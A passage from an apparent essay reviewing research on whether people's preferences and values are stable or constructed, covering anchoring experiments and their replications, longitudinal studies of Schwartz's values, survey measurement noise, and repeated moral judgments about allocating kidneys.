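The best-known evidence that people can build orderly valuations on an arbitrary starting point comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). The researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, and might have to buy at a price within that limit. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

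But over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. They seemed to have little idea how much the products were worth to them in dollars, though they could easily rank similar products. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness.

Ariely and colleagues explain it with the example of a student buying wine whose number ends in 25. She would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle and between $10 and $50 for a better one, but hasn't settled on an exact figure for either. Asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, she could go either way. If she says yes, she must then value the better bottle at more than $25 to avoid contradicting herself. If she had instead refused to pay $25 for the better bottle, she would have had to value both below $25. Her answers will be consistent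 in either case, because she remembers the first one and fits the rest around it. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembered all her choices and accepted that they should fit together would never contradict herself.

Shoppers might take an odd number as a hint about the price, or be unsure what they are buying. So in the other experiments, Ariely and colleagues mostly let people hear an unpleasant, high-pitched noise, then had them set a price for listening to it. In one experiment with 132 people, some first said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others said whether they would for 50 cents, and the rest went straight to pricing. Everyone then priced noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each, and heard the noise whenever their price was below one the computer drew.

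Participants who had started with 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average to hear the noise, and those who had started with 10 cents asked for 40. Both groups sensibly asked for more when the noise was longer. Prices fell a little after the first three trials, but the gap between the groups did not narrow over the nine trials, even though participants had heard the noise several times.

Social security numbers still influenced the prices people set when the stakes were larger. In an experiment with noises of up to ten minutes, people with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average to listen, and those with low numbers asked for $3.55. The order of the noises mattered too. People who priced the ten-minute noise first asked for $5.16, while people who worked up to it from shorter ones asked for $7.15. Both groups had started with a moderate price for the first noise, then raised it for longer noises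 or lowered it for shorter ones.

Auctions did not remove the effect of the starting number. Ariely and colleagues asked 53 students a question about either 10 cents or a dollar, then had them bid against each other in groups of six to eight. The bids within each group drew closer together, as Tufano's did. But bids in the dollar groups stayed apart from those in the 10-cent groups, and students earned an average of 59 cents per noise in the former and 8 cents in the latter. Everyone in a group had started from the same number, so learning from each other only reinforced it.

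The first number students saw also influenced them more than later ones. Some students saw the numbers 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, each with a different noise, and others saw them in reverse. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three numbers, so the order shouldn't have mattered much if they were treating the numbers as information. But students who started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents for the third noise, even though they had just seen 10 cents, while those who started with 10 cents asked for 45.

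Defenders of the discovered view have a decent reply to some of this. After one experiment, people ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, and their social security numbers had no detectable effect on where they ranked it. In another experiment, the starting number made no significant difference to whether people preferred the noise or having a finger squeezed in a vise. So perhaps people know what they dislike most and are only bad at putting a price on it. That would be an institutional problem, or at least a problem with the pricing task, and not evidence that the preference is missing.

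I don't think this reply can cover everything, because a person can also prefer 50 cents to silence, or silence to 50 cents. Ariely and colleagues also found the effect without using money. They asked 59 people to choose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. To avoid the drink, people who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds of it, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes.

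### A smaller effect than it looked

Later researchers have mostly found weaker effects of arbitrary numbers. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis tried the same manipulation and found very little effect on valuations of ordinary goods and none on valuations of bets. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and got a smaller difference, which could have been due to chance. In 2020, Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof asked a large sample of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price, and the price did not change their valuations. When people then traded the wine, valuations within each trading group moved closer together.

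Tufano had the same problem in his vinegar experiment. To make bids differ between markets, he first asked students whether they would drink the mixture again for 5p, 25p or £1.25, but the question had no significant effect on their bids. He suspects this was because his students bid by answering yes or no to a list of prices, whereas Ariely and colleagues asked people to come up with a figure. People who have to produce a number themselves may be more influenced by one they have just seen.

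A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides combined 53 studies of how seeing a number first affects what people will pay or accept. It found a moderate overall effect, smaller than in the early studies. The effect was larger when the numbers were not random.

A visibly random number probably shifts people's valuations somewhat in some settings and not at all in others, and it is unlikely to triple what they would pay for a keyboard. There was never much doubt about the orderly half of the finding, that people demand more money to hear a longer noise and will pay more for a better wine. The failed replications weaken the claim that people have no idea what things are worth to them. They weaken the case for shaping less, because prices in Tufano's markets drifted apart even though his arbitrary numbers had failed to shift valuations. Market prices and expectations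 about prices seem to influence people more reliably than social security digits do, perhaps because a price looks relevant.

Valuations may also stay steady because people base them on prices they have seen outside the laboratory. *Why Context Influences Preferences ...* proposes that people who have to name a price think of what similar goods cost elsewhere, so the other options in front of them affect the prices they name less than the choices they make. A shopper who always values a bottle of wine at about £10 may therefore have a settled taste for it, or she may be recalling what similar wine usually costs.

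### Hard choices and easy ones

If practice can create a preference, the kind of practice should matter. Hoeffler and Ariely gave 84 students different introductions to unpleasant noises, which varied in loudness, length and how many points they earned. Some students only read descriptions of the noises, and some also heard them. Others made choices between two noises, either easy choices, where the noises differed only in points, or hard choices, where they had to give up one advantage to get another. All the students then made 45 hard choices and rated the noises.

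Students in the first three groups contradicted their final ratings less often as they went through the 45 choices. Those who had practised on hard pairs showed no significant trend, which Hoeffler and Ariely take as a sign that their preferences had already begun to settle. This is suggestive at best, because the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly between the groups. Confidence differed much more clearly. Students who had practised on easy pairs felt surer of their preferences than those who had practised on hard ones, though they had no better grounds for it, so confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has worked out what she wants.

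In another of Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments, 39 students made 12 choices between microwave ovens and then rated all the ovens. Their choices conflicted with these ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Hoeffler and Ariely describe this as preferences becoming stable, which seems right, but it fits both views equally well. Conflicts would fall if students were gradually discovering preferences they already had. They would also fall if students were forming preferences as they chose, because their last few choices would agree best with ratings they gave straight afterwards. To separate the two, Hoeffler and Ariely would have needed to start students off in different directions and see whether they ended up liking the same ovens.

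They also point out that some tastes change with experience rather than settle. Most people dislike their first beer, start with sweeter and lighter ones, and come to prefer bitter ones later. A beginner who prefers light beer may be right about her own taste, and experience may create her later love of bitterness rather than uncover it.

Amir and Levav (2008), in *Choice construction versus preference construction*, argue that repeated choice can teach people how to choose in one setting without teaching them what they prefer. The shopper who picks the £40 pillow because a slightly worse one costs £45 will soon pick it without hesitation if the shop always offers the same pillows. But she has learned to spot the better deal, not how much comfort is worth to her, so she may be as unsure as ever when the £45 pillow is gone. Someone who practises without the £45 decoy has to weigh comfort against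 money, so her preference is more likely to stay the same in a different shop.

This is evidence against the idea that repetition reveals a preference, because a revealed preference should not change when an irrelevant pillow is removed. It also suggests a limit to what repetition can create. Direct experience of the options may not remove the influence of context either. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects*, people could try the options and learn which they liked. The other options on offer still seemed to affect their choices, but in the opposite direction from usual.

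### Back to normal in fifteen minutes

The best evidence that some constructed preferences vanish almost at once comes from the second experiment by Simon and colleagues. In it, 82 students chose one job from each of two pairs described to them, then rated the jobs' features again after a short break. In three of the four groups, one for each job chosen, the ratings had returned to roughly their original level within 10 to 15 minutes. The exception was the group that chose a better-paid job with a long commute and a cubicle. Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suggest that giving up so much for money may have made those students think about the decision differently.

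The shifts also exaggerated students' preferences rather than reversing them. On average, students chose the job that their earlier ratings already slightly favoured, then briefly favoured it more. Simon and colleagues think this temporary shift is useful because it lets people make a close decision with some confidence without tying them to the same priorities next time. For example, someone who talks herself into a long commute for one job can still count commuting against the next offer.

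The students' return to their earlier ratings fits the discovered view, but it doesn't show where those ratings came from. Students may have constructed them years earlier or while filling in the first questionnaire. The jobs were imaginary, and the experimenters told the students that the offers had fallen through. Simon and colleagues accept that people may keep rebuilding a preference if they keep returning to the decision, as when a driver regrets her choice of car every time she fills it up.

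In 2012, however, Tali Sharot and colleagues reported that a change in preference after a choice could last for years. Whether an effect lasts may depend partly on whether people remember what they chose and have a reason to stand by it. A student who asked for 60 cents to hear a noise, and has to price the same noise a minute later, has an obvious precedent, while one who briefly thought that a cubicle wasn't so bad may have nothing to remember.

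The shaping experiments leave a similar gap. Tufano's sessions lasted about 45 minutes, Isoni and colleagues' a little over an hour, and most of the noise sessions about 25 minutes. Students from different markets left with different valuations, but the experimenters did not bring them back a week later to see whether the difference had lasted. If the high and low groups' valuations had converged again by then, shaping would look much more like the effect on the job ratings, a temporary shift in an existing preference. Owners of the poor bet lowered their asking prices as soon as they changed groups, which gives some reason to expect that the valuations would converge at least partly.

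## How stable are people's core values over the years?

Core values are broad guiding aims such as security, benevolence or self-direction. If any preferences last, these seem the most likely to. Psychologists who study core values have followed the same people for years, in some cases for more than a decade, unlike most experimenters who study bets or noises.

Most of this research uses a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. He distinguishes ten values, which fall into four groups.

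| Group | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Freedom, an exciting life, pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Success, wealth |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Social order, politeness, humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Honesty, protecting the environment |

"Conservation" here means keeping things as they are, not protecting nature. The values form a circle in the order listed, with the last value next to the first. Neighbouring values tend to go together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

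Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, give the example of an employee whose boss asks her to do something she objects to. If she complies, she acts on conformity and security, which are close together on the circle of values, and goes against self-direction, which is opposite them. Freedom and obedience conflict because they so often call for opposite actions, not because they are opposites by definition. Most people therefore value one side of the circle more than the other.

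Researchers measure these values with questionnaires. In one, people rate more than fifty terms as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). In another, they read short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes surprises and wants an exciting life, and rate how similar each one is to themselves. Researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from their individual ratings, because some people rate everything as important.

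### Keeping one's place and keeping one's priorities

Values can be stable in one sense and change a lot in another. Suppose three people rate security and freedom twice, ten years apart.

| | Security, first | Freedom, first | Security, later | Freedom, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Cara | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Ben gives security the highest rating of the three on both occasions, followed by Ann and then Cara, and their order on freedom doesn't change either. Rank-order stability, the extent to which people keep their position relative to one another, is therefore perfect. But the average rating of security has risen from 3 to 5, and Ann and Ben, who used to put freedom above security, now do the reverse. Only Cara shows what psychologists call profile stability, meaning that she has kept her own order of priorities.

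To predict whether Ann would give up some freedom to be safer, we need to know her profile, the order in which she ranks her own values. Knowing that she still cares less about security than Ben does doesn't help. Bardi and colleagues credit this point to Schwartz and the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who argued that a person's own order of values matters most because most choices involve a conflict between at least two values.

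To measure profile stability, researchers correlate a person's ratings of all the values at one time with her ratings at another. The correlation is 1 if she keeps the values in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if she reverses the order.

### Twelve years in the Netherlands

In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (2022), Leijen, van Herk and Bardi followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. The survey covered nine of the ten values. Over the whole twelve years, the correlation between a person's earlier and later value profiles averaged 0.61, with a median of 0.70. Very roughly, a correlation of 0.70 means that someone keeps three out of four pairs of values in the same order.

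People differed a lot. A quarter had correlations above 0.84 and a quarter below 0.47, and one person had almost reversed the order of their list. The youngest generation, who were 28 or under at the start, averaged 0.48, compared with 0.64 for people born between 1946 and 1964.

These figures overstate how stable people's own priorities are. Dutch people tend to rank benevolence high and an exciting life low, so even two strangers' profiles would look fairly similar. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2025), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, allowed for this when they surveyed 465 high-school students four times over three years. Each student's profiles correlated at 0.66 on average across surveys. The correlation fell to 0.45 for distinctive profiles, which include only how a student's priorities differed from the average student's.

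Other panel studies report mainly rank-order stability. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. The average correlation was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, so people's values seem to have become more stable as they got older. Individual value profiles also became more stable, with three-quarters of participants having profile correlations above 0.45 in the first interval and above 0.61 in the second. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and described participants' value priorities as highly stable, except for women's conservation values, which were most stable at about age 50.

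| Study | People | Interval | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues, adolescents | 465 | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the value |
| Vecchione and colleagues, young adults | 270 | 4 years, twice | 0.69, then 0.77 |
| Bardi and colleagues, Australian adults | 135 | 2 years | 0.26 to 0.58, depending on the value |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 |
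| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 | 12 years | 0.44 |

It would be surprising if people in their twenties really had steadier values over four years than Dutch people with an average age of 50 had over one. The studies used different questionnaires, and some of the difference probably comes from how well each one measures values.

### How noise hides stability

People misread questions, tick the wrong box and have bad days. Even if their values never changed, their scores would not correlate perfectly from one survey to the next. The reliability of a questionnaire is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, with noise making up the rest. If the noise on one occasion has nothing to do with the noise on the other, then

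observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability at first × reliability later)

With an observed correlation of 0.60 and a reliability of 0.75 both times, the true correlation is 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80.

These are realistic numbers. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites an average correlation of 0.75 over six weeks, which is too short a time for most people's values to change much. Bardi and colleagues put the usual correlation over two years at around 0.60. But they also cite correlations of about 0.90 over a month, and with a reliability of 0.90 the true two-year correlation would be only 0.67. A reliability of 0.75 would also raise the second correlation among the young adults from 0.77 to an impossible 1.03, so their questionnaire was probably more reliable than that.

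The Dutch panel offers another way to estimate the noise. The average correlation was 0.532 between surveys one year apart and 0.525 between surveys three years apart. If people's values had been changing quickly, the correlation should have fallen clearly over the extra two years, so most of the instability must have been noise or passing moods. If that was true of all the instability in the first year, dividing the observed twelve-year correlation of 0.441 by 0.532 gives a true correlation of about 0.83.

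Researchers more often estimate reliability from how well a person's answers to related questions agree at a single sitting, which gives a lower figure for stability. For self-direction in the Dutch panel, this reliability was 0.685, and correcting for it raises the twelve-year correlation from 0.48 to 0.70. The methods disagree because a person's mood affects all their answers at one sitting, so this method does not separate the effects of a bad week from the person's values.

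Some of the noise appears within minutes. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, had 101 people rank Schwartz's ten values by importance twice in a row. People who saw the same labels both times kept about 78% of the pairs in the same order, hardly more than the typical member of the Dutch panel kept over twelve years. Among all participants, including those who saw new labels, the top-ranked value changed 54% of the time and the sixth 81%.

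The comparison is a little unfair, because the Dutch scores mostly average several ratings for each value, which cancels out some of the noise. Liang and colleagues had another 100 people pick the most and least important values from each of 11 short lists, and worked out the order from their picks. When the labels stayed the same, the two orders had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.55 for ranking. People may have remembered some of their picks. Still, many small choices appear to produce a steadier order than a single ranking, which is what we would expect if people have lasting priorities but report them unreliably.

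### Does change last?

When researchers correct for noise, they assume that a true score lies underneath it. Sociologists have tried to test a similar assumption by looking at what happens after people change their answers. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two possibilities. People may have settled dispositions, so that their answers vary around a fixed baseline and return to it, or they may update, so that each change sets a new baseline.

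To tell these apart, researchers need to ask people at least three times. Suppose a woman rates her agreement with some statement as 2 out of 4 in 2006 and as 4 in 2008. If she has changed her mind for good, the best guess for 2010 is 4. If she has a settled disposition, both answers are equally good evidence of it, and the best guess is their average, 3. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two possibilities in one equation:

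third answer = *α* + *β* × [*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer]

Here *β* measures how well people's earlier answers predict their later ones, *φ* is the weight of the more recent answer, and *α* is a constant. If nobody updates, *φ* is 0.5. The more lasting changes people make, the closer *φ* gets to 1.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions about attitudes and habits from the General Social Survey, a large American survey in which the same people answered the same questions three times over four years. Most of the changes they saw didn't last. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people, and more common for public behaviour, such as going to church, than for private attitudes. But the method may miss some updating, because noise pushes *φ* towards 0.5.

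Four years is also a short time. Lersch, in *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), used panels lasting up to several decades and found that people do make lasting changes. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, pointed out that the two sides had mostly argued about whether people change at all, when the useful question was how much. They put the average change that Lersch found at only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. They also divided the variation in answers to 609 questions, from seven panels in five countries, into three parts.

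| Source of variation | Usual share |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between people | 55% to 70% |
| Steady change within people | 3% to 8% |
| Everything else | 22% to 37% |

"Everything else" includes mistakes, passing moods, and answers that people put together during the interview. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that some researchers wouldn't call this part error, because they think people construct their answers afresh each time and have no true answer for the survey to measure.

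Evidence that people have settled dispositions is weaker evidence against constructed preferences than it may seem. A woman who has never thought about a question may construct an answer from whatever comes to mind, and do so again two years later. If she draws on the same memories and loyalties each time, her answers will vary around a fixed baseline and she will look settled. Yet she may have no stored answer, only lasting memories and loyalties from which she builds a new one each time.

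### Peace activists grow up

The best evidence that values change comes from two long German panels. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) studied 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from 1999 to 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46, and a representative panel of 19,566 Germans over 26 years. They conclude that people's values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than before, and that all four groups of values change up to the age of 40.

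The average changes among the activists were small. On a nine-point scale, their rating of conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16, roughly 0.4 standard deviations, while openness to change dipped and then returned to its starting point of 4.76. But at 28 they had rated openness slightly above conservation, and by 46 they rated conservation clearly higher. A half-point shift was enough to reverse the average order of these two opposing groups of values, much as it was reversed for Ann and Ben.

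A little over 40% of the variation in the activists' scores came from the same person answering differently in different years. Most of these changes followed no consistent direction. Steady trends accounted for only 3% to 5.5% of the total variation, which is close to what Edelmann and colleagues found for other questions.

The representative panel is harder to interpret because its questionnaire was not designed to measure Schwartz's values. Smallenbroek and colleagues measured conservation by how important people considered a happy partnership and having children. These ratings could rise because people in their thirties have partners and children, even if their feelings about order and tradition stay the same.

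Smallenbroek and Stanciu also reanalysed the Dutch panel, using 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, and found that values kept changing until late adulthood, though more among younger people. Leijen and colleagues had kept only people who answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of those who started, and people who keep responding for twelve years may have unusually steady values. The reanalysis makes complete stability after 25 very unlikely but is compatible with slow change.

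### Discovering values or growing into them

If Plott is right, people's values should become more stable with experience, and on the whole they do. But this would also happen if people formed their values when young and then mostly kept them. To help tell these explanations apart, we can ask whether people whose values changed had previously been mistaken about what they valued.

The activists seem to have come to care more about security because they had more to protect. Only 19% of them had children at the start, compared with 63% at the end, and most had since finished their education and found jobs. They may instead have always cared about social order and politeness without noticing until their forties, but that seems less likely. The change doesn't mean their earlier values were wrong, just as acquiring a taste for bitter beer doesn't mean you were wrong to dislike it before.

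Big events seem to change people's values more than age does. Bardi and colleagues gave the Australian adults a list of upheavals such as bereavement, and the values of those who had been through more of them in the past two years had changed more. Age had a smaller effect, which could have been chance. However, *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* (Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle, 2014) found no link between life events and changing values among 79 middle-aged people over nine years. Both samples were small. Even if the link is real, a bereavement could either change what someone values or show her what she had valued all along.

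Bardi and colleagues cite an example that is harder to explain as discovery. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people rated security as more important, but their ratings later fell back to the earlier level. Someone who had discovered that she cared about security more than she had realised would presumably have kept rating it higher. These people were more like Kiley and Vaisey's settled respondents, who react to events and then return to their baseline.

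Hedonism offers the clearest sign that values form early. In the Dutch panel, younger generations valued pleasure and comfort more than older ones, but no generation's rating changed over the twelve years. If people learned from experience how much pleasure mattered to them, at least the youngest generation's rating should have changed. People seem to have settled how much they value pleasure by their twenties, perhaps because of how they grew up. Leijen and colleagues suggest that growing wealth and more relaxed childhoods may explain the difference between generations.

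When people come to care more about one value, they tend to care slightly more about its neighbours on the circle of values and less about its opposites. Bardi and colleagues found this in four studies of German-speaking pupils, British students and Australian adults, over periods from three months to two years. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because in three of the studies they measured each value relative to the person's average, so a rise in one value had to mean a fall in at least one other. But the arithmetic doesn't require the fall to be in the opposite values.

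Bardi and colleagues explain the pattern with the example of the employee and her boss. If she comes to care more about both obedience and independence, she will feel torn every time he asks for something objectionable, and will eventually give one of them up. They think she makes her values consistent because the conflict is unpleasant. She could end up either obedient or independent, just as people who started from different numbers in the noise experiments ended up with different but orderly prices. The four studies also fit the view that people discover their values, because if people's real values already form a circle, anyone learning about them would change in the same pattern.

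Plott also expects people to need feedback, but they get little of it on their values. A seller who asks too much for a bet soon misses a sale, whereas someone who overrates ambition may spend ten years in a demanding job before she suspects it. If she never tries an easier job, she may be no more able to find out than Alice was with celeriac.

### Cameras at the station

Someone's values can be stable without determining her view of a particular policy. For example, a woman who has put security slightly above freedom for twenty years could either support or oppose a city proposal to install face-recognition cameras at her local station.

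To see why, assume that she weighs the two values against each other in the simplest possible way. Write *s* and *f* for how much she cares about security and freedom, *G* for the security she thinks the cameras would add, and *L* for the freedom she thinks they would take away. She supports the cameras if

*s* × *G* > *f* × *L*

Suppose she gives security a weight *s* of 6 and freedom a weight *f* of 5. If she thinks the cameras would add 2 units of security and reduce freedom by 3 units, she compares 12 with 15 and opposes them. Her neighbour has the same values but thinks the cameras would add 3 units of security, so he compares 18 with 15 and supports them. If someone robs a friend of hers at the station, she may adopt her neighbour's estimate and support the cameras too, although her values haven't changed.

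Her ranking implies only that she will support the cameras if she expects to gain at least as much security as she loses in freedom. If she expects to gain less, the answer depends on how much more she cares about security, which a ranking doesn't show. The ranking also doesn't settle whether the cameras count as security, since someone who distrusts the police may feel less safe with them.

The formula also favours the idea of fixed answers, because it assumes that people weigh everything that matters to them. In the road-safety study, most people who chose directly favoured one programme, and most who filled in a missing figure favoured the other. People in both groups probably cared about lives and money, and the procedure probably affected which they attended to, since the two groups are unlikely to have had such different values.

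Wording matters even when people rank the values themselves. Schwartz treats a name such as "security" and its description, "clean, national security, social order", as the same value. Some people in Liang and colleagues' ranking experiment saw the names on one occasion and the descriptions on the other. The agreement between their two rankings fell to 0.31, which means they reversed about a third of the pairs within minutes. They tended to rank security higher by its name, and benevolence higher by its description, "helpful, honest, forgiving".

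People's answers to a survey question can vary even when their underlying positions are stable. In the General Social Survey, Americans said several times over four years whether the government should do more to solve the country's problems or leave more to individuals and private businesses. According to Edelmann and colleagues, lasting change accounted for less than 1% of the systematic variation in their answers, so people's underlying positions hardly moved. Yet 37% of all the variation was fluctuation that followed no trend. An interviewer who knew someone's usual position could have predicted her average answer over many years quite well, but could still have been wrong about her answer in any one interview.

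## Do people give the same value judgment when asked twice?

Someone can rank security above freedom for twenty years and still waver over whether her local station should have security cameras. To measure how much people waver on particular moral questions, researchers have to ask the same people the same question more than once. The most detailed evidence comes from people deciding which of two patients should get a kidney.

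Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. People saw eight facts about each patient, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and whether they had committed violent crimes. The study had five sessions, about two days apart, and each had 60 of these choices and took about 22 minutes. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of them completed all five.

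Six of the cases came up twice in every session, so someone who completed all five sessions judged each one ten times. Keswani and colleagues changed the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions to stop people recognising the repeats.

In two of the six cases, nearly every fact favoured the same patient. Two others were more evenly balanced. In one, patient A was obese and had no dependent children, while patient B was of normal weight and had three. But A didn't drink and had no convictions, while B had been having a drink a day and had two convictions for serious crimes. The other four facts were the same for both. In the last two cases, the patients differed on all eight facts, with four in favour of each.

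Keswani and colleagues use response stability to measure how far a person sticks to one answer:

response stability = times she chose the patient she chose more often ÷ times she saw the case

Response stability is the share of a person's answers that match her usual one. If she chose A eight times out of ten, her response stability is 0.8. It can't fall below 0.5. (The paper introduces the measure as the share of answers that depart from the usual one, but its formula gives the share that match.) On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case, and least often when nearly every fact favoured one patient.

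A figure of 20% reflects more inconsistency than it suggests, because even people who answered by tossing a coin would look fairly stable. In ten tosses, the more frequent side accounts for 62% of the tosses on average, so coin-tossers would depart from their more frequent answer only 38% of the time, or 34% if they saw the case six times. On the least stable case, people were therefore roughly midway between perfect consistency and coin-tossing. Perhaps everyone wavered a little, or perhaps half of them were certain and the other half answered at random.

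### Close calls

People might waver most when two patients seem about equally deserving. To test this, Keswani and colleagues assume that each person gives each fact a certain weight, and estimate the weights from her choices in the cases that came up only once. They then measure how difficult a case is for her:

difficulty = −|Σ weight × (A's value − B's value)|

Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.2 to each year of life gained and 0.5 to each dependent child. Patient A would gain 15 years and has one child, while patient B would gain 10 years and has three. Then

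difficulty = −|0.2 × (15 − 10) + 0.5 × (1 − 3)| = −|1 − 1| = 0

The difficulty is zero, the highest possible, because the two patients are balanced for her. If A would gain 25 years instead of 15, the sum would be 0.2 × 15 − 1 = 2 and the difficulty would be −2, so the choice would be easier.

In the statistical model behind this measure, the sum is also the logarithm of the odds that she picks A. When the sum is 0, she is equally likely to pick either patient, and when it is 2, she picks A about 88% of the time. So she would depart from her usual answer about one time in eight, even though her weights never change.

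As expected, people were less stable on cases they found difficult. They were also less stable if their choices depended on many facts, and slightly less stable if they took longer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise, because it is related to how people deliberate. But a person with fixed weights who made small random errors would also change their answer mostly on close calls, since a small error can tip a close call but not an obvious one. The result therefore fits the view that people have a ranking and report it imperfectly about as well as the view that they construct one each time.

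*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study by some of the same researchers, helps to rule out carelessness. It ran up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two experiments, 52 people judged each repeated case up to 20 times. Response stability averaged at least 99% on cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% on three cases that divided people. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six cases.

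After each choice, people had to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and could go back. They went back less than 2% of the time, so they rarely thought they had chosen by mistake. Unusual answers also took longer than usual ones, in one case an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. If people had changed their answers because they were rushing, the unusual answers should have been faster.

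Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some people may have been indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients equally deserving can pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday without changing her mind. She still has a preference, but it is a tie. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients themselves would hardly be indifferent. An AI tool that learned from her choices should therefore treat those choices as a tie, rather than as a judgment that one patient deserves more.

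Exact ties can't explain much of the wavering, though. With several facts about each patient, someone's weights would balance perfectly only by coincidence, yet nearly everyone wavered on at least one case. Researchers could test for a tie by giving patient A one extra year of life. Someone who was indifferent before should now choose A every time. If she still goes back and forth, she either can't compare the patients that precisely or weighs them afresh each time.

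Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then used the models to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person on different days agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Even for an invented person who followed one rule perfectly, the models agreed on only 88.6%, because 60 choices aren't enough to identify the rule exactly. The small gap between 79.6% and 73.4% understates how much more people resembled themselves than each other, because the models of different people used each person's answers from all their sessions, which made those models less noisy and so more likely to agree.

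### Simpler rules or tired people?

If people discover their moral preferences with practice, their judgments should settle over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues looked for this in the rules that people seemed to follow. For each session, they estimated what share of a person's choices each of the eight facts accounted for, and combined the shares into a measure of complexity called entropy:

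entropy = −Σ share × ln(share)

Entropy is 0 for someone who looks only at the number of children, and it is ln 8, or about 2.08, for someone who gives all eight facts equal influence.

Among the 196 people with the more stable answers, entropy fell modestly from session to session (the correlation between session and entropy was about −0.2), and they relied more and more on whichever fact mattered most to them. Among the other 208, entropy started higher and stayed high, and most kept changing how much weight they gave each fact.

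Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for the simpler rules. People may have started with a complicated view and worked out what they cared about, in which case their later choices reflect well-formed preferences. Or they may have got tired after a few hundred choices between imaginary patients and started checking only, say, who had more children. An AI developer who wanted to learn these people's values should trust the later choices if the first explanation is right and the earlier ones if the second is.

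A further result slightly favours fatigue. At the end of the fifth session, people scored how much each fact had influenced them. These scores matched actual choices least well among the people with the most stable answers. They relied on few facts but said that more had mattered. If they had worked out that only one or two facts were important, they would presumably have said so. But the difference between the groups was barely significant, and the groups did not clearly differ when people ranked the facts or described their strategy in words.

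These people's stable answers may also not have come from practice. The patients in all six repeated cases differed in their number of dependent children, so someone who always favoured the patient with more children would have had perfect response stability from the first session, whether she had thought hard about it or just wanted to finish.

People's rules also didn't clearly become stable. Models of the same person matched slightly less closely the further apart the sessions were, which suggests that at least some people's rules were gradually changing. If only their errors had varied, the time between sessions shouldn't have affected how closely the models matched.

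A defender of the discovered view could fairly object that this study gave people little chance to discover their preferences. The participants got practice, but not the incentives or feedback that Plott also requires. They earned the same whichever patient they chose, and because the patients were imaginary, they never saw anyone live or die as a result. Choosing an imaginary patient for the tenth time tells you very little about what you value, unlike trying celeriac, which tells you whether you like it. The participants were also laypeople, and the study lasted only days, whereas a transplant doctor has years of real cases to learn from.

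### Trolleys a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, left more time between askings. They gave 288 people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one, as in the well-known runaway trolley case. People rated each act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), and were asked again about a week later with the characters' names changed. A week after that, 241 of them answered a third time.

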